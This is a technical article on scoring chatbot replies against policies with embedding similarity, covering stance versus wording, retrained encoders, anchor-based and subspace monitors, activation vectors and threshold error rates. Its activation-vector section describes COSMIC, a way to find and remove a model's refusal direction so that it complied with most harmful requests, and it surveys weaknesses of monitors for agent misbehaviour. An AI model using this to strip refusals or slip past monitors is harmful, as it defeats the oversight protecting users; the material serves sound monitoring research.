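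They split each embedding into a part that represents stance and a part at right angles to it that represents everything else. Let $a$ be a person's own statement, $m$ a statement that agrees with it and $n$ one that disagrees. Because the two parts are at right angles, the difference in cosine is a simple sum:

$$\cos(a,m) - \cos(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{stance}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

Cosine gives both terms equal weight. People who agree often use similar words, so on ordinary data the second term tends to help. In tests with four encoders, people's approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the fifth of statements closest to their own than for the most distant fifth. But the tests don't show which term was responsible for the difference.

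Blair and colleagues therefore tested the two terms against each other. One of their statements is that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A version in which "legal" becomes "illegal" and religion does have a place in politics had a cosine of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.82 for a paraphrase of the original argument.

GPT-4o wrote 875 such sets from real participants' statements. Three common encoders usually scored the opposite stance as closer to the original than the match. In most of Cao's cases, the same encoders had scored the paraphrase above the negation, probably because Cao's paraphrases often shared words with the original, while these matches used different ones. Chance is 50% in every column of the table.

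| Encoder | Paraphrase above negation (Cao) | Same stance above opposite stance | Same stance above opposite stance, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 79.8% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 71.5% | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| E5-large | 76.7% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| Sentence-T5-XL | not tested | 48.3% | 80.0% |

The last column shows the effect of training on artificial triplets. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, had one language model write five opinions on each, and had another rewrite some of them. Each triplet contains an opinion, a match with the same stance in different words, and a distractor with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. Training adjusts the encoder so that the opinion has a higher cosine with the match than with the distractor.

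They prove that such triplets push in the right direction. Suppose a scorer multiplies $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ by a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 for ordinary cosine. The training penalty is the average of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta_{\text{stance}}-\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{other}}}\right).$$

Suppose that $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ favours the distractor on average for any given stance parts of the three texts. The penalty then rises as $\lambda$ increases from 0, and it keeps rising because it is convex in $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1 therefore gives a lower penalty than cosine.

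For example, suppose $\Delta_{\text{stance}}$ is 0.05 and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is −0.10. Cosine gives −0.05, which ranks the distractor first. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the total is +0.02, which ranks the match first. Training for too long could make $\lambda$ negative, and the encoder would then penalize shared wording. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this.

The large gains in the table may partly reflect the way GPT-4o writes, because it generated both the training triplets and the test sets from the same instructions. The votes on 11 deliberation datasets are a fairer test because none of this material was in the training data. They come from 1,462 participants and cover topics such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. After training, Sentence-T5-XL ranked 68.6% of pairs of statements in the order the participant preferred, up from 65.2%. The other three encoders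 gained between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Training lowered accuracy on some datasets, such as the one on universal basic income, where it fell from 69.2% to 61.9%.

Using participants' votes worked better. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged, learned a separate linear map for each dataset that reduced each embedding to 20 numbers, and compared statements by distance in that smaller space. Accuracy reached 77.6% on the votes and 81.1% on the artificial sets, although the maps were not trained on any artificial examples. This is good evidence that the original embeddings already contained information about stance, but cosine similarity mixed it with the other information they held. About 50 labelled comparisons were enough to match the general training.

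A developer with labelled replies could learn a similar map for a policy. But Blair and colleagues mainly tested whether the map ranks statements correctly for each person, not whether its scores would work with a fixed threshold.

### Adjusting or retraining the encoder

Cao proposes a lighter correction that leaves the encoder alone and changes the weight of each dimension. It needs a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation. Cao calculates how much each dimension contributes to the paraphrase's lead over the negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average contribution of dimension $k$, scaled so that the largest is 1, its weight is

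$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}.$$

The constant $a$ controls the strength of the correction. When $a$ is 0, all the weights are equal and the cosine is unchanged. When $a$ is 2, the most useful dimension gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that contributes nothing. Multiplying both embeddings by these weights rescales the axes. This kind of rescaling made cosines look arbitrary earlier, but here labelled examples determine the scale.

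These weights raised the average accuracy of eight encoders at choosing a paraphrase over a negation from 77.3% to 81.9%. The encoders' correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about 0.01. The weights did not transfer well to SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms, as in "not dangerous" for "safe". Accuracy there rose only from 58.6% to 61.0%, where chance is 33.3%. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised accuracy to 73.7%. The health service would therefore need examples of the reversals it expects in its own replies.

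Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder itself, all-mpnet-base-v2. They first used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negated versions used "not", "no", prefixes such as "un-", antonyms and other constructions, while the hedged versions added words such as "probably". They then trained the encoder with a form of InfoNCE that treats the hedged version as the sentence's match and uses the negated versions, instead of unrelated texts, as non-matches.

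| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that differ in a negation (NevIR) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Searches that exclude something (ExcluIR) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Similarity of sentences with negations (Cannot) | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| Altered medical statements (M3-Counterfactual) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |

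Each NevIR test has two opposite searches and two documents, and an encoder passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both searches. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The original encoder did worse because it tended to rank the documents the same way for both searches, which guarantees one mistake.

The variety of negations seems to matter more than their number. An earlier encoder, NegMPNet, was trained from the same model on about 80,000 pairs from negation datasets, but scored only 18.1 on NevIR.

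The losses in search and clustering would make sense if the training reduces the influence of topic, which those tasks depend on. A policy check involves neither task, so the health service could use a retrained encoder for the check and keep the original for search. Training a language model directly can also worsen its performance on other tasks. When Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same data, its NevIR score rose from 74.0 to 78.1, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that further training improved the scores of BERT and RoBERTa, two models often used as the starting point for encoders, on nine negation benchmarks.

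Truong and colleagues train an encoder to move the hedged version of a claim closer to the original, and their list of hedging words includes "may", "should" and "must". This suits scientific claims, where "probably true" is closer to "true" than "false" is. But in a policy, changing "You must check with a pharmacist" to "You may check with a pharmacist" removes a duty. An encoder trained this way could become less sensitive to that change, though Truong and colleagues did not test obligations.

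An encoder could separate every sentence from its negation and still fail to separate compliant replies from violations. "Don't take one tablet, take two" breaks the dosing rule even though it contains a negation, while "A pharmacist can work out the right amount for you" follows the rule without one. The benchmarks mostly compare texts that differ in a negation or an antonym, so they don't test for this. Before adopting a negation-trained encoder, the health service would have to test it on real replies, including pairs with similar wording in which only one gives a dose.

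## Choosing and building the policy vector

A developer also has to choose which text to build the policy vector from. The wording of the rule often works badly, although it is the obvious choice.

### Embedding the rule itself

A policy vector made from the rule's text needs no examples or labels. But a reply that breaks the rule can score higher than one that follows it, because the violation is about the rule's subject and the compliant reply may not be. For example, "At your weight, take two tablets every six hours" will usually score higher against a rule forbidding dosing advice than "The clinic opens at nine on Saturdays".

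Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured how much more a query's subject affects cosine similarity than its instruction does. Each query joined an instruction, such as "Find arguments supporting", to a claim, and they used three encoders to retrieve the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best encoder overall, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. That figure would be about 50% for an encoder that always matched the claim but was unaffected by the instruction, if each claim had as many arguments for it as against it. Deleting the word that named the side, such as "supporting", raised the query's cosine similarity with a wrong-side argument by only 0.036 on average.

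Sparacino and colleagues then trained the encoders on examples in which the wrong answer always concerned the right claim. Qwen's share of wrong-side arguments fell to 2%. But on a set of arguments written by GPT-5, its share of arguments that took the right side on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. For another encoder, Instructor-XL, that share rose from 7.5% to 22.6%. They call this "topical collapse", because words such as "refutes" had started to outweigh the subject. More varied training examples reduced the problem in the stronger models. An encoder with this fault might place the dosing rule close to any refusal, even a refusal to give legal advice.

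A cross-encoder is a slower network that takes two texts together as input and returns one score, so it could in principle detect that an argument takes the wrong side. In this test, re-sorting the original encoder's results with a cross-encoder lowered the wrong-side share only from 39.7% to 38.5%, and re-sorting the retrained encoder's results raised it from 2% to 35.3%.

### Averaging examples

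The developer can instead collect $n$ example replies, embed each one as a unit vector $a_i$, and use the average as the policy vector:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

A policy vector built by averaging the embeddings of example texts resembles the outputs it will be compared with. Averaging partly cancels incidental differences in wording and keeps what the examples have in common.

The average can still be some distance from every example. Take 25 examples in which every pair has a cosine of 0.3. The squared length of their average is

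$$\|p\|^2 = \frac{25 + 25\times 24\times 0.3}{25^2} = 0.328.$$

The dot product of any one example with the average is (1 + 24 × 0.3)/25, which is also 0.328. Dividing by the length of the average gives a cosine of √0.328, or 0.57. With a threshold of 0.60, the check would reject every reply the developer used to build the policy vector. A new reply with a cosine of 0.3 to each example would score 0.3/0.57, or about 0.52.

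Averaging vectors has the same effect as averaging scores. For any output $x$,

$$\cos(x,p) = \frac{1}{\|p\|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(x,a_i),$$

and the length of $p$ is the same for every output, so the two methods rank outputs identically. SecureCAI, which averages a response's cosines to five principles, is therefore comparing the response with a single blend of all five.

Averaging the examples works badly when they fall into separate groups. If half of them refer the patient to a pharmacist and lie at (1, 0), and the other half explain what a medicine is for and lie at (0, 1), the average points along (1, 1). Every example then scores 0.71, while a reply halfway between the groups, which resembles neither, scores 1.

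Prohibitions make this worse, because a reply can comply with "do not give dosing advice" by being about anything else. The average of the chatbot's acceptable replies represents a typical reply, so a harmless answer about parking would score low against it, while a dose given in the chatbot's usual friendly tone might score well. Violations have more in common with one another than acceptable replies do, which is another reason for the health service to average examples of dosing advice and flag the replies closest to that average. This could also flag refusals such as "I can't tell you how many tablets to take", because they are about dosing too.

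### Subtracting an unwanted reference

A contrast score uses two references, a wanted one $w$ and an unwanted one $u$. If $x$, $w$ and $u$ all have length 1,

$$\cos(x,w)-\cos(x,u) = x\cdot(w-u).$$

The dot product of an output with the difference between the wanted and unwanted references is the output's projection on that difference, multiplied by the difference's length. Subtracting one reference from the other removes anything they share. For example, the first axis might represent the subject of dosing, and the second whether the text declines to give a dose (positive) or gives one (negative). If the wanted reference is at (0.8, 0.6) and the unwanted one at (0.8, −0.6), their difference is (0, 1.2), which no longer includes the subject. A reply that declines, at (0.9, 0.2), has a dot product of 0.24 with this difference, and a reply that gives a dose, at (0.9, −0.2), has a dot product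 of −0.24.

| Reply | Cosine with wanted | Cosine with unwanted | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to give a dose | 0.84 | 0.60 | +0.24 |
| Gives a dose | 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| Gives the opening hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring against the wanted reference alone ranks the violation above the reply about opening hours. The contrast score ranks the violation last, so a cut-off just below 0 would flag it and pass the other two replies. The two dosing replies score 0.24 from zero because the references are 1.2 apart and each reply lies 0.2 from zero on the second axis. References that are closer together, such as a rule and its reversal, would give smaller scores.

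The length of a single averaged policy vector doesn't affect the cosine. In a contrast score, however, the lengths matter if the developer subtracts the raw averages, because more varied examples have a shorter average. Suppose the wanted average has length 0.57 and the unwanted one 0.80, and a reply has dot products of 0.40 and 0.45 with them. Subtracting the raw averages gives a score of −0.05. Rescaling both averages to length 1 before subtracting corrects for the lengths and gives the difference between the cosines, 0.70 − 0.56 = +0.14.

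The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it concerns the rule. If the wanted replies are long and polite and the unwanted ones are short and blunt, the score partly measures length and politeness. The safest examples are matched pairs that answer the same question in nearly the same words, where only one gives a dose. People naturally write reversals this way. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, compared with 6% for a faithful rewrite. That overlap causes errors in a check with one reference, but it helps a contrast score because the subtraction cancels the shared wording.

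Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a score of this kind in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* to study what happens when language models polish people's social media posts. For each contested topic, they separately averaged the embeddings of human-written texts labelled "in favor" and those labelled "against". They converted a post's similarity to the two averages into a number from 0 to 1, then combined the results from five encoders, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. By this measure, Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favor" on every topic they show for it except atheism, despite instructions to preserve the posts' meaning.

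Tsirtsis and colleagues also told the models to hold particular political views. As those views became more conservative, the measured shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This is good evidence that the score responds to stance, but it is weaker evidence of how often the score is wrong, because they included only human posts that their classifiers had already labelled correctly. They built separate references for each topic, so they did not need a single direction for "in favour" across all subjects. The dosing rule covers one subject, so it could work the same way, but a rule such as "be impartial" would need references for each subject users might raise.

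Comparing texts with reference documents predates modern encoders. Wordscores, a 2003 method, places party manifestos on a scale this way, and Blair and colleagues relate their learned map of people's preferences to it.

### Using only the nearest anchor texts

Instead of blending all the examples, a developer can store them separately as anchor texts and average only the $k$ highest cosines:

$$\text{score}_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top }k} w_a\cos(x,a)}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top }k} w_a},$$

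where $w_a$ is a weight, normally 1. If a reply has cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with three anchors and 0.2 with 22 others, its top-three score is 0.70, while its average over all 25 is 0.26. The reply only has to resemble one kind of acceptable answer. Using the single nearest anchor would give 0.80, but then one badly chosen anchor could decide the result.

The number of anchors also affects the score. The three best matches out of 35 anchors tend to be closer than the three best out of 25, even if all the anchors are irrelevant. A developer who adds unwanted anchors without adding wanted ones therefore lowers every contrast score.

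Wang's Nautilus Compass (May 2026), a monitor for coding assistants, scores each prompt by subtracting its top-three score for unwanted anchors from its top-three score for wanted anchors. It doesn't score outputs, so its results are only indirect evidence about checks on them. The anchors are short texts of 8 to 40 tokens. A wanted anchor might describe checking that a website is live after an update, and an unwanted one might describe putting a secret key in a file because the project is small. Users can mark alerts as right or wrong, which raises or lowers the weights of the anchors involved.

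Wang wrote 50 prompts that fit the wanted patterns and 50 that fit the unwanted ones, then changed the monitor one step at a time.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abstract maxims, averaged into one vector | 0.51 |
| Anchors rewritten to resemble prompts | 0.79 |
| Top three anchors instead of the average | 0.79 |
| BGE-M3 instead of a small Chinese-language encoder | 0.84 |
| Ten unwanted anchors added after studying the errors | 0.92 |

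Rewriting the anchors helped far more than changing the encoder. The new anchors were full sentences in the first person and present tense, and Wang credits their grammatical form for the gain. But they also described concrete actions, while the maxims stated principles, and the test doesn't separate the effect of grammar from that of content. Either way, the health service should write anchors that look like its chatbot's replies.

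Wang argues that averaging 25 varied anchors produces a vague vector, but replacing the average with the top three anchors raised the AUROC by less than 0.001. The main benefit was that the monitor could now show which anchors had matched.

The figure of 0.92 is too optimistic. Before the last step, Wang found that the monitor had misclassified 23 of the 50 unwanted prompts, and based the ten new anchors on those errors. The final score therefore comes from prompts that helped shape the anchors. The set is also small enough for chance to matter, as a random score reached 0.44 on it instead of 0.50. A generic list of bad-behaviour keywords, used as anchors, scored 0.75. About half of the lead over this baseline came from the last step, although Wang attributes all of it to careful anchor writing.

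The AUROC of 0.83 on real coding sessions is a better guide to performance on new prompts. But it comes from Wang's abstract, and the section describing the test leaves the results for later and doesn't give the number of prompts, so even this figure is hard to assess.

Replacing cosine with a cross-encoder raised the AUROC from 0.9232 to 0.9240, but the cross-encoder took 36 times as long. Wang argues that the gain was small because anchors are too short for a joint reading to reveal much more than cosine does. The anchors had also been tuned on the same prompts using cosine, which left the cross-encoder little room to improve.

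Subject matter still caused errors in practice. Automatic notifications from the coding software set off false alarms because their technical vocabulary resembled some unwanted anchors. Wang estimates that filtering out these notifications removed about 80% of the false alarms.

A correct alert may not change what the assistant does. Wang gave six language models 20 risky prompts, with and without the monitor's warning, and another model scored the responses from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.010 higher with the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Resistance to made-up past agreements improved by 0.071, but this was the only significant result among four measures, so it is weak evidence.

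### A subspace for each policy

People can break the dosing rule by naming a number of tablets, pointing to a line on a syringe, or telling a patient to double yesterday's amount. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) uses several directions for each policy to cover this variety. Together the directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane in ordinary space. The paper builds and uses these subspaces in four steps.

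1. A small language model, adapted as an encoder, turns the policy's description into a vector.
2. A trained network called the compiler turns that vector into eight directions in a space of 256 dimensions. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and they form the columns of a matrix $U_p$.
3. The same encoder reads the user's question and the reply together and maps them to a unit vector $z$ in the same space.
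4. The system computes the projection energy $e_p = \|U_p^\top z\|^2$, which is the share of the squared length of $z$ that lies inside the policy's subspace.

For example, let $z$ be (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and let the subspace be the plane of the first two axes. The energy is 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. Energy lies between 0 and 1, and for a random vector in 256 dimensions and a subspace of 8 dimensions, it averages 8/256, or about 0.03.

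If the subspace has only one direction $u$, the energy is

$$e = (u\cdot z)^2 = \cos^2(u,z).$$

Squaring a cosine removes its sign, so 0.7 and −0.7 both give 0.49. Adding more directions does not recover the sign, because $z$ and $-z$ have the same energy in every subspace. This would be a serious defect with an ordinary encoder. In the earlier example, squaring the contrast scores would give the same score to the reply that declines and the reply that gives a dose.

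*PolicyMem* can tolerate the loss because it learns what its subspaces represent from labelled violations. Training moves each unsafe example towards the subspaces of the policies it breaks. For a safe example, the correct answer is a "null" option with a fixed score, which the system selects only when the energy in every policy's subspace is low. Safe replies therefore end up nearly at right angles to the violations, rather than opposite them, so the amount of energy is enough to tell the two apart. If the training data includes refusals to give a dose, the labels can also teach the system that these should have low energy despite their subject.

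The measurements suggest that the training works as intended. In 400 unsafe replies, the average energy was 0.618 for the policies that annotators said the replies broke and 0.098 for all others. Bei and colleagues also scored each reply by its highest energy under any policy, which separated unsafe from safe replies with an average AUROC of 0.958 across five safety benchmarks. When they left one benchmark and its policies out of training and tested on it, the average was still 0.930. These figures are the most direct evidence for the geometric score because they depend on it alone.

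The full system then condenses the energies into seven numbers, such as the highest and the average, and passes them to the language model, which answers "safe" or "unsafe" without seeing the text. One such system, with 3 billion parameters and 77 policies, averaged an F1 of 0.880 for unsafe replies. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. WildGuard, the best competing system on this average, reached 0.863. Bei and colleagues trained *PolicyMem* on examples from all five benchmarks but ran its competitors as released, so familiarity with the datasets may explain part of its lead.

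*PolicyMem* is also good at identifying which policy a reply has broken. Its mean average precision, which is 1 when the broken policies always rank first, was 0.863, compared with 0.587 for a prompted Qwen3-8B. The order of the policies doesn't affect the ranking because each policy has its own stored subspace. In a version that took the policies as a text list, shuffling the list changed the top-ranked policy in 28.3% of unsafe cases.

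In one ablation, Bei and colleagues replaced the subspaces and the energy calculation with an ordinary neural network that worked on the encoded policy descriptions. The F1 for unsafe replies fell from 0.880 to 0.777. This shows that the geometric design helps, but they did not test subspaces with one direction, so it is unclear whether a policy needs several. Using 4, 8 or 16 directions per policy worked well, while 32 did worse. With 32, the 77 policies would need 2,464 directions in a 256-dimensional space, so the subspaces have to overlap heavily.

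A description is enough to add a policy, but naming the broken policy precisely takes labelled examples. When Bei and colleagues added the 20 policies of the Aegis 2.0 benchmark from descriptions alone, detection reached 92% of the level of a system trained on that benchmark, but precision in naming the broken policy was only 0.271. With 50 labelled examples per policy, that precision rose to 93% of the trained system's level.

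Detection without examples probably worked because the new policies resembled those already stored. Bei and colleagues prove a bound that fits this explanation. If a reply has an energy of 0.8 in the ideal subspace for a new policy, and that subspace is within a distance of 0.1 of a stored one, the reply's energy in the stored subspace is at least 0.7. The subspace for an unusual in-house rule may be far from every stored one, and then the bound guarantees little.

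The method is less convenient than a plain cosine check. Each check takes 28 milliseconds, but that is on a data-centre graphics processor, and each of the five benchmarks supplied between 13,000 and 136,000 training examples. The health service would probably start from an existing system and add its own labelled examples.

### Vectors from the model's activations

A policy vector can also come from the activations of the model that writes the replies. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are built by contrasting these activations.

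Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, describe the procedure. The developer prompts the model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then prompts it to avoid that trait. A scoring step checks how strongly each response expresses the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations $h$ in the two conditions:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

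According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, this process can run automatically from a plain description of the trait. For the dosing rule, one prompt could tell the model to name exact doses and the other to refer patients to a pharmacist, with the same questions used for both.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a reply by averaging its layer 20 activations over the response tokens and taking the dot product with the persona vector. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product grows with the length of the activation vector, so it reflects how strongly the trait is present as well as the direction.

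The score measures the model's state as it writes, which may differ from what its words show. It could reveal a tendency towards flattery in a response that looks neutral, but that tendency alone would not mean the response violated the policy. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between a model's activations in its usual assistant role and its average activations while playing other characters from a list of 275. All three open-weight models they studied moved away from the assistant end of the vector in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, but much less when helping with code or writing.

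They then tested whether this movement predicts harm. Models that had moved further from the assistant end in one turn were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 (roughly 15% to 27% of the variation). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The vector measures departure from the usual role, which can be harmless.

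The subject of the conversation matters too. Lu and colleagues found that the embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Similarly, a patient's question about tablets might raise the cosine similarity with a dosing vector, whatever the model then wrote.

Developers can test an activation vector by changing the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes, which text embeddings don't allow. When Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the direction, harmful responses to prompts that assigned the model a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, without loss on four tests of ability. This shows that the direction influences behaviour as well as correlating with it.

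*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses cosine similarity to choose an activation vector rather than to score replies. The researchers wanted to find the direction that makes a model refuse. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a candidate direction for each of five token positions in every layer. They then added each candidate to the activations for harmless requests and removed it from those for harmful requests. They chose the candidate that made each group's activations most similar, by cosine, to the other group's original activations.

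Siu and colleagues chose cosine because a distance measure would penalize differences in how strongly the model expresses refusal. Cosine depends on where the origin is, as the shifted label vectors showed, although Siu and colleagues say it does not.

COSMIC doesn't use the model's output text, so it can work even when the model refuses every request. Siu and colleagues instructed models to refuse everything while using COSMIC to choose among the candidate directions, and most of the chosen directions worked about as well as those chosen without the instruction. Computing the candidates requires a contrast between two conditions in which the model behaves differently, and the method did much worse for some models when the instruction was also in force during that step. Removing the chosen direction made Qwen2.5-72B comply with 89% of harmful requests when the instruction applied only during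 selection, but 17% when it applied during both steps.

If a model refuses to show a trait even when prompted, there are no activations for that trait from which to compute the difference that gives the policy vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers can sometimes instead take the vector from a related version of the model with different fine-tuning.

All these methods need access to the model's activations, so the health service could use them only if it ran an open-weight model itself or if the provider computed the scores. It could also pass a closed model's replies through an open model and record the open model's activations. Debnath and colleagues similarly pass short stories written by GPT-4o through GPT-J-6B, an older open model. But those activations show how GPT-J-6B processes the text, not how GPT-4o wrote it, so the open model serves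 as another text encoder.

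## Turning the score into a pass or fail decision

The developer must pick a threshold before a cosine can be used to pass or fail a reply. The health service's check flags any reply that scores below 0.60 for review by a person. The detection rate is the share of violations that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags.

### What moving the threshold changes

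Raising the threshold makes the check flag more violations and more acceptable replies. Suppose that acceptable replies score 0.70 on average and violations 0.55, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08. The AUROC is then 0.91, but the error rates depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Acceptable replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
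| 0.55 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 73% | 11% |
| 0.65 | 89% | 27% |

AUROC summarizes every possible threshold at once, so it doesn't show how the check behaves at the one the developer chose.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) measured this trade-off in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*. Semantic caches save money by reusing an old answer when a new question has a high cosine with an earlier one. But two questions can be close and still need different answers, such as "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription". With a threshold of 0.80, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11.4% of requests on one benchmark and 34.3% on another. At 0.99 these figures fell to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache could reuse far fewer answers. A human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels for very similar questions, so the true error rates are somewhat lower.

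A developer who has examples of violations can set the threshold to reach a target detection rate. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this with conformal prediction, which sorts the scores of several hundred known errors and places the threshold so that about 95% of them are flagged. The check should then catch about 95% of new errors of the same kind.

The method puts no limit on false alarms. Sinha applied it to hallucinations, answers that the source documents do not support. On HaluEval, a set of real ChatGPT hallucinations, a cosine threshold caught 94.5% of them but also flagged every correct answer. Combining the cosine with two other measures and lowering the detection target to 80% still flagged 90% of correct answers.

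### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's replies break the dosing rule, and that the check flags 90% of violations and 5% of acceptable replies. Among 10,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

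If $\pi$ is the share of replies that break the rule (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching every violation would raise this share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% would raise it to about 50%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance.

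Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged reply. A reviewer would read 6.5 flagged replies for each violation found, compared with 100 if they read replies at random. If the system blocked flagged replies automatically, it would withhold 495 harmless replies to stop 90 violations.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of the false references and 41% of the genuine ones, so if 2% of references were false, only 4.0% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 48% of the false references but just 5% of the genuine ones, so 16% of its flags would be right under the same assumption.

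*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict from an AI agent's early steps that it will later act unethically. At a base rate of 8%, all of GPT-5.4's flags were right, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but only 35% of its flags were right. The 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which may differ from how often agents misbehave.

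Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not depend on the base rate, so they are safer to report when the test set has an artificial mix of cases. Ordinary accuracy can mislead. In one of Sinha's tests, 92% of the texts contained hallucinations, so an accuracy of 91.6% was no better than flagging every text.

### How wording gets confused with the decision

The calculation above assumed a check that detects 90% of violations. In August 2026, Scott Frias published *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of whether cosine thresholds in working software detect changes of meaning. Each gate compares two texts and acts at a fixed cosine cut-off. For example, LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building language model applications, has a grader that accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8. A filter in LangChain, a similar toolkit, discards a document as redundant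 at a cosine of 0.95. Frias read the code of eleven possible gates and found that nine were real cosine thresholds, set between 0.30 and 0.95.

Such a gate is hard to test because shared wording is a confounder, meaning that it varies along with whether two texts agree. People usually change far fewer words to reverse an instruction than to restate it, so in a naturally written test set the opposite pairs share most of their wording and the agreeing pairs share very little.

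Frias first compared ten reversals with ten restatements of this natural kind, using nine encoder configurations on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations the AUROC was 0, so every reversal scored higher than every restatement, and it was never above 0.040. This test can't show whether the encoders responded to the wording or the decision, because the two always changed together.

### A test that separates the two

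The solution is to write four versions of each text, combining the same or opposite decision with high or low lexical overlap. For the dosing rule, "Do not give individual dosing advice", they might be:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Do not give personal dosing advice | Never tell a patient how much medicine to take |
| Opposite decision | Do also give individual dosing advice | Tell each patient how much medicine to take |

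Both high-overlap versions have a Jaccard index of 5/7 with the rule, and both low-overlap versions share no words with it. Comparing the two texts in a column therefore tests how the score responds to the decision when overlap is fixed, and comparing the two in a row tests how it responds to wording.

Frias built 80 pairs in this way, from ten starting texts for each of two tasks. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct and whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Frias matched the overlap before running any encoder, so the choice of pairs could not favour one encoder over another. The nine configurations came from seven models, some run with different settings.

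| What differs between the pairs | AUROC across the nine configurations |
|---|---|
| Wording (decision held fixed) | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Decision (overlap held fixed) | 0.440 to 0.815 |

The median score for the decision was 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other, so most encoders responded to a reversal once the wording was matched. The configuration used in the production system that Frias audited scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is about chance.

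The gap between the two rows is partly due to the design, because the high- and low-overlap texts differ greatly in wording. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed only slightly, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, with medians of 0.72 and 0.74. These values are about the same as those for the decision. Wording dominates the score in practice largely because natural reversals and restatements differ so much in how many words they keep.

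The best encoders did considerably better on the comparison that matters most for a gate, between a full reversal and a paraphrase with equally high overlap. The BGE encoder scored 0.900 on the first task and 0.790 on the second, and mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. Frias also withdrew an early headline claim that reversing a text moves its embedding less than restating it does. The claim held in all 180 comparisons with natural wording, but when overlap was held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36. Naive test sets therefore make encoders look much worse than they are, and Frias suggests that this is one source of the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation.

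### Why a good encoder can still fail at one threshold

An encoder can rank every matched pair correctly and still have no threshold that works. Suppose it gives these cosines with the original rule:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Opposite decision | 0.90 | 0.60 |

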